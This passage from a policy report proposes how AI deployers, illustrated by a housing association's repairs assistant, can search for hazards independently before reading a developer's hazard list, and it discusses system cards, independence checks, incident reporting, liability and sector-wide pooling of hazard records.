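The case for searching first is reasonable but not strong. Only Kunar's experiment separates marked from unmarked targets, and its participants were 20 novices who spent a second or two on each image. The diagnosis studies conflict on which order gives better answers. Still, searching first adds little time, from no measurable difference to about two minutes per case, and it suits a task in which people add to a list instead of choosing one answer. It is a sensible default for a team that knows its own service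 well, provided the team then works through the developer's whole list.

Deployers should read the list first when a hazard could hurt someone before the search is over. Suppose a health chatbot already gives 5,000 answers a day, and the developer warns that one in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose. If the deployer searched for two weeks before reading that warning, about seven such answers would reach users. The same applies to a security flaw that attackers are already using, or to a fault that could delete real records while staff are testing the product.

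Reading such warnings first may also do little harm to the search. The early AI flags barely influenced the veterinary radiologists on findings that needed immediate care. They identified these findings in 67% of flagged cases when they saw the flags first and 65% when they judged first. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results, so it is weak support. Kunar's participants missed fewer correctly marked cancers when the marks appeared immediately, which is a reason not to delay a specific warning that is probably right.

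Urgency is a better test than severity. A catastrophic hazard in a product that nobody uses yet can wait two weeks, as long as the team deals with it before launch, but a moderate hazard in a live service may not be able to wait. A deployer should also check at the start whether the developer's usage policy forbids the planned use, because there is no point in searching for hazards if it does. Someone who takes no part in the search could read the documents and pass on only the urgent hazards and any such ban, so that the others search without seeing the rest of the list.

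## How could a developer hand over its analysis without closing the search?

A developer can help deployers search for themselves by sending its analysis in two parts. The first contains urgent warnings, any banned uses and a description of the system. The second contains the full hazard list, which the deployer opens after making its own list. Evidence supports only some of these steps, and nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

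| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer sends urgent warnings, banned uses and a description of the system | Proposal, with weak support from an experiment on marked X-rays |
| 2. The deployer's team members write down hazards alone, then pool them | Good evidence for writing before talking, mixed evidence for searching before reading a list |
| 3. The team dates its record and gives a copy to an outsider | Fingerprint laboratories keep such records, which expose later changes but may not prevent errors |
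| 4. The team opens the full list and responds to every entry | Proposal, because doctors and radiologists often ignored advice that came late |
| 5. The team searches again with the list open | Proposal |
| 6. The team explains the differences and tells the developer what it missed | Proposal, although chemical companies reported gaps more often when the law required it |

### A worked example

Suppose a housing association with 6,000 homes buys an AI assistant that reads tenants' repair requests, rates their urgency and books a tradesperson. The developer sells the same assistant to many landlords. The case and all its figures are invented.

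On Monday the developer sends a short description of what goes into the assistant (messages and photos), what comes out (a rating and a booking) and where staff can step in. It adds one warning, that the assistant sometimes rates a repair as routine when a tenant mentions headaches and a faulty boiler, which can be signs of carbon monoxide poisoning. This warning can't wait because the association plans to try the assistant with 50 tenants that week.

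People could still die if the developer holds back the rest of the list and misjudges what is urgent for a landlord it barely knows. The association's safety manager, who takes no part in the search, therefore reads the whole list on Monday and passes on anything that could hurt someone that week. The team gets the list on Friday, even if its search is unfinished, and the developer reports any new danger at once. If the assistant were already serving tenants, everyone should read the list before searching. A developer afraid of blame might mark every hazard as urgent, which would defeat the purpose, so a hazard should count as urgent only if it could harm someone before Friday.

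The team consists of a call handler, a scheduler, a gas engineer, an IT manager and a tenant. Each spends two hours following a repair request through the system and listing what could go wrong, aiming for eight hazards. After a two-hour meeting they have 27 different hazards, and they send a dated copy of the record to the association's auditor.

A small landlord with nobody trained in hazard analysis can still attempt this search, because it draws mostly on knowledge of tenants, buildings and staff, which even a three-person office has. An untrained team will probably find some hazards and miss most, as the students in Fleming and England's experiment did. It would also have to rely on the developer's list for hazards inside the model.

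On Friday the team opens the developer's list, which has 40 entries, and compares it with its own.

| Where the hazard appears | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | 12 | The assistant confirms an appointment that doesn't exist |
| Developer's list only, relevant | 17 | An update changes how the model rates urgency |
| Developer's list only, not relevant | 11 | Wrong advice about rent, a feature the association has switched off |
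| Team's record only | 15 | A tenant describes a dangerous leak politely and gets a low rating |

The team responds in writing to all 40 entries, giving a reason for each of the 11 it rejects. The merged record has 44 hazards. The team then searches for another hour with the list open and adds four more, which it marks as later additions. One comes from an entry about misread photos, which makes the call handler think of tenants who have no smartphone and can't send a photo.

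Next, the team works out why the lists differ. Of the 17 relevant hazards it missed, 13 were inside the model, where the team couldn't see them. The other four concerned the association's own work, such as tenants who report the same leak twice, so the team knows where to look harder next time. Of the 15 hazards the developer missed, ten depend on the association's own arrangements, such as an engineer who doesn't receive alerts at night. The other five could affect any landlord, and the association reports them to the developer.

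### Is the repeated work wasteful?

The first search took 20 hours of staff time, and 12 of the 27 hazards it found were already on the developer's list. Roughly nine hours therefore went into finding hazards that the association could have read about in that list.

It is uncertain how much the team gained by searching before it read the list. Unaided, it found 12 of the 29 relevant listed hazards, or 41%. If it found unlisted hazards at the same rate, the 15 it found were out of about 36, by the same reasoning as in capture-recapture. Judging by the medical students' results, reading the list first might have lowered that rate by up to about 12 percentage points, so the team might have missed about four of those 15 hazards, or none.

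It is reasonable to spend nine hours finding perhaps four more hazards when a missed one could leave a family with a gas leak. A landlord that uses AI to draft its newsletter could sensibly skip the separate search and read the list. The duplicates are also of some use, because the association can learn from them how much its team tends to miss.

### What the developer's document should contain

A bare list of hazards doesn't show where the developer looked. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register, an organisation's record of its risks, also state the scope, assumptions and methods of the search, and any changes between versions. It would help deployers if the register also listed what the developer did not examine and what only the deployer can assess.

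| Part | Entry for the repairs assistant |
|---|---|
| Uses and settings examined | Typed requests in English from tenants of ordinary flats and houses |
| Methods | Step-by-step review of the booking process, 3,000 test messages, two weeks of red teaming |
| Assumptions | A member of staff reads every "routine" request within one working day |
| Not examined | Sheltered housing for older people, and requests that relatives send for a tenant |
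| For the deployer to assess | Who acts on an emergency at night? What happens to requests the assistant can't classify? |
| Changes since the last version | New software for reading photos, three hazards added |

The assumptions may be the most useful part. If the association planned to have staff read only the urgent requests, it would learn from this entry that one of the developer's safeguards was missing. The entry has to be specific enough to check. "Appropriate human oversight" would be as unhelpful as the vague phrases that inspectors found in chemical safety data sheets.

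The entries for the deployer to assess are questions because a question gives staff somewhere to look without supplying the answer. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI companies have no standard way to divide responsibility where their components meet, and these entries also help with that problem. But a developer could use this part to pass awkward hazards to the deployer, so it should have to explain why it can't assess each one itself and provide the facts the deployer needs.

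Developers of the most capable models already write some of this material. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires those that follow the EU's Code of Practice to report to the EU's AI Office their assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into products. They must also report foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. The summary they may have to publish needs only a high-level account of the results and safeguards. Giving deployers an edited version of the assumptions would take little extra work, although the Code covers only large-scale risks.

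Standards bodies could also ask for these entries. By October 2026, the EU had published only one of its planned standards for high-risk AI and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

### The Hazard-Aware System Card

Sidhpurwala and colleagues, from the software company Red Hat, propose a standard document called the Hazard-Aware System Card. Its first required part describes the system's components, data sources, intended use and scope. The second lists hazards found before release, the probability of each for a given input, and the safeguards against it. The third records the security flaws and hazards that the developer has fixed. Each hazard has an AI Safety Hazard (ASH) identifier, such as ASH-2025-0023.

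In one example, people get dangerous medical advice from a health chatbot by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer notices a rise in complaints, gives the hazard an identifier, strengthens two safeguards and publishes a new version of the card with a log of changes. A clinic using the chatbot could see from the log what went wrong and test its own service for the same fault.

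The card therefore covers versions, safeguards and fixed hazards well. It also describes the intended use, but none of its required parts covers what the developer did not examine, what only deployers can assess, or hazards that deployers have found. Sidhpurwala and colleagues mention red teaming and ethical reviews as sources for the hazard list, but do not require developers to record which methods they used.

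They define a safety hazard as unexpected behaviour outside the system's intent and scope, which could also keep hazards off the list. The developer writes the scope, partly to exclude known problems that the developer can't or won't fix. The case of the engineer who gets no alerts at night wouldn't count as a hazard, because the assistant behaves as intended.

Computers can read the card, so a deployer's software could block any system with a listed hazard and no safeguard. That would catch some careless releases, but a system would pass if its developer had never discovered its worst hazard. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that AI agents could download cards and decide whether to use a system, which would leave out the deployer's own search. Software could also support that search by keeping the hazard list closed until the deployer uploads a dated record of that search, and the card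 could include fields for the missing information.

### Checking that the search was independent

A regulator, or the association's own board, may want to know whether the team searched for hazards or only reworded the developer's list. The checks below are proposals, and a determined deployer could get around each one.

| Check | Sign of a real search | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Count the unlisted hazards | The team found several | Split one hazard into five, or add trivial ones |
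| Compare the wording | The first record shares little text with the developer's list | Have a language model rewrite the list |
| Read the rejected entries | The team gave specific reasons | Have a language model write the reasons |
| Check the dates | The team finished its record before opening the list | Read another copy first |
| Bring in a second team | It finds few serious hazards that the first team missed | Choose a friendly team, or show it the first record |
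| Compare the record with later complaints | The record covers most of the problems users report | Write vague entries, or log few complaints |

Requiring deployers to find a minimum number of unlisted hazards would be unfair to those with a thorough developer, because few such hazards might remain. The overlap between the deployer's list and the developer's is more informative. The association's team found 12 of the 29 relevant listed hazards before opening the developer's list, along with 15 others. If it had found 27 of the 29 and nothing else, an inspector would have good reason to suspect that someone had already seen the list. A dishonest team could hide this by leaving a few listed hazards out of its first record.

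Dates are weak evidence that a team worked independently when the developer publishes its hazard list online, as frontier developers do in their system cards. Team members may have read the card months earlier, or asked a language model that repeats much of it. An honest team can at least record which members have already seen the list.

A second team is the most thorough check before launch but also the most expensive, so a regulator might use one for a random sample of deployers. The choice of team matters. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external audits in which the AI company chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes stop bad results from being published. The remedies they review include public or pooled funding, having the regulator assign auditors from a list in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. These remedies would also suit checks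 on deployers.

An inspector could get much of the benefit in an afternoon by picking three hazards from the first record and asking the staff who recorded them to show where each could occur. Staff who had copied the entries would have to study their own service to prepare, which is the purpose of the search.

Any fixed pass mark would encourage deployers to aim for it. Regulators would do better to use the quick checks to decide whom to inspect, and to use later complaints to judge how well deployers searched.

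### Reporting hazards back to the developer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to report dangerous systems. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must also tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Both duties concern high-risk systems in use, so they give little guidance to a team that finds a fault before launch.

The European Commission explains that developers who follow the Code of Practice must tell the companies and people using their models how to report serious incidents. These developers must also consider incidents and near misses when they next list large-scale risks. A report about a flood or a weapon could therefore change the list that other deployers receive, but one about a mishandled repair probably wouldn't.

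In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws, four of them run by developers. Three of those four accept security vulnerabilities, and the other accepts safety incidents. A fault that isn't a security problem and hasn't yet hurt anyone doesn't clearly belong in any of these four. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know which channels existed, and there was little sign that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

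One reporting form accepts hazards as well as vulnerabilities and incidents. It has six required fields, and the reporter can send the completed report to several developers, agencies and databases at once. The team that built it consulted 49 experts on the design, but none came from a hospital, council or similar deployer. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

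Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the person reached it. Most existing forms collect only the model's name. The housing association could add the results of a small test, for example that the assistant rated a leak through a light fitting as routine in 6 of 20 polite messages but only 1 of 20 blunt ones. The developer could then reproduce the fault without knowing anything else about the association.

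The association's contract could also require the developer to reply within 30 days and to warn other customers if it confirms a hazard. Such terms could matter a great deal, since when reporting was optional, most chemical companies didn't tell their suppliers about a use that wasn't covered.

### Would liability discourage candour?

Developers and deployers may both be afraid to put hazards in writing. If a developer lists what it didn't examine, an injured person's lawyer will know where to start. If a deployer records a hazard and does nothing, it may look worse in court than one that never thought of the hazard. But a dated record can also show that a deployer took care.

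The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that sharing safety information loses its value if companies fear penalties or lawsuits. It recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. The forum represents six large AI companies that would benefit from lighter duties, but its concern about penalties and lawsuits applies just as much to a housing association.

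The EU's Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm actlegal cautions in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it is not yet clear whether this principle will hold in practice. The principle also doesn't cover a list of hazards that haven't harmed anyone. Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that readers might treat documented risks as evidence of negligence, but they propose only a safeguard against attackers, which is to publish hazards in general terms and share exact attack methods only with trusted parties.

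Lawmakers could protect hazard records from use in court, except where an organisation knew of a serious hazard and ignored it. The exception is needed because a deployer could otherwise record hazards without fixing them. Some lawyers would still advise clients to write less because of the exception, so legal protection would probably reduce the problem but not solve it.

### Sharing the search across a sector

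Landlords that use the same assistant could pool their hazard records through a trade association. Suppose 40 landlords use it, and each team has a 30% chance of finding any given hazard that affects them all. If five teams search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 83%, and with ten teams it is about 97%. Ten landlords could therefore do the full 20-hour search each year, in rotation, while the other 30 spend five hours on their own buildings and staff and then read the pooled record. That would take 350 hours a year in total, instead of the 800 needed if all 40 did the full search. Small landlords could also contribute what they know about their tenants and rely on the pooled record for the rest.

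Real teams would do worse than this, because people with similar training tend to miss the same obscure hazards. The pooled record could also narrow the search of anyone who reads it, just as a developer's list could. Each landlord should therefore submit its own dated record before it can see the others'.

In March 2025 the AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement limits what recipients may do with the information, and the forum designed the system to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The forum reports that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no figures. Deployers aren't part of the agreement, and most of their hazards would fall outside its three categories. A trade association could still copy the legal arrangements.

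A pooled record would also give deployers more influence. A developer can easily dismiss one landlord's complaint about polite tenants as a local problem, but the same complaint from twelve landlords is harder to dismiss. Ziosi and colleagues note that central reporting could also help regulators and civil society organisations identify patterns of failure. The landlords would have to agree on who may see the record, because a tenants' group would want to know about dangerous faults that some landlords would rather keep private.
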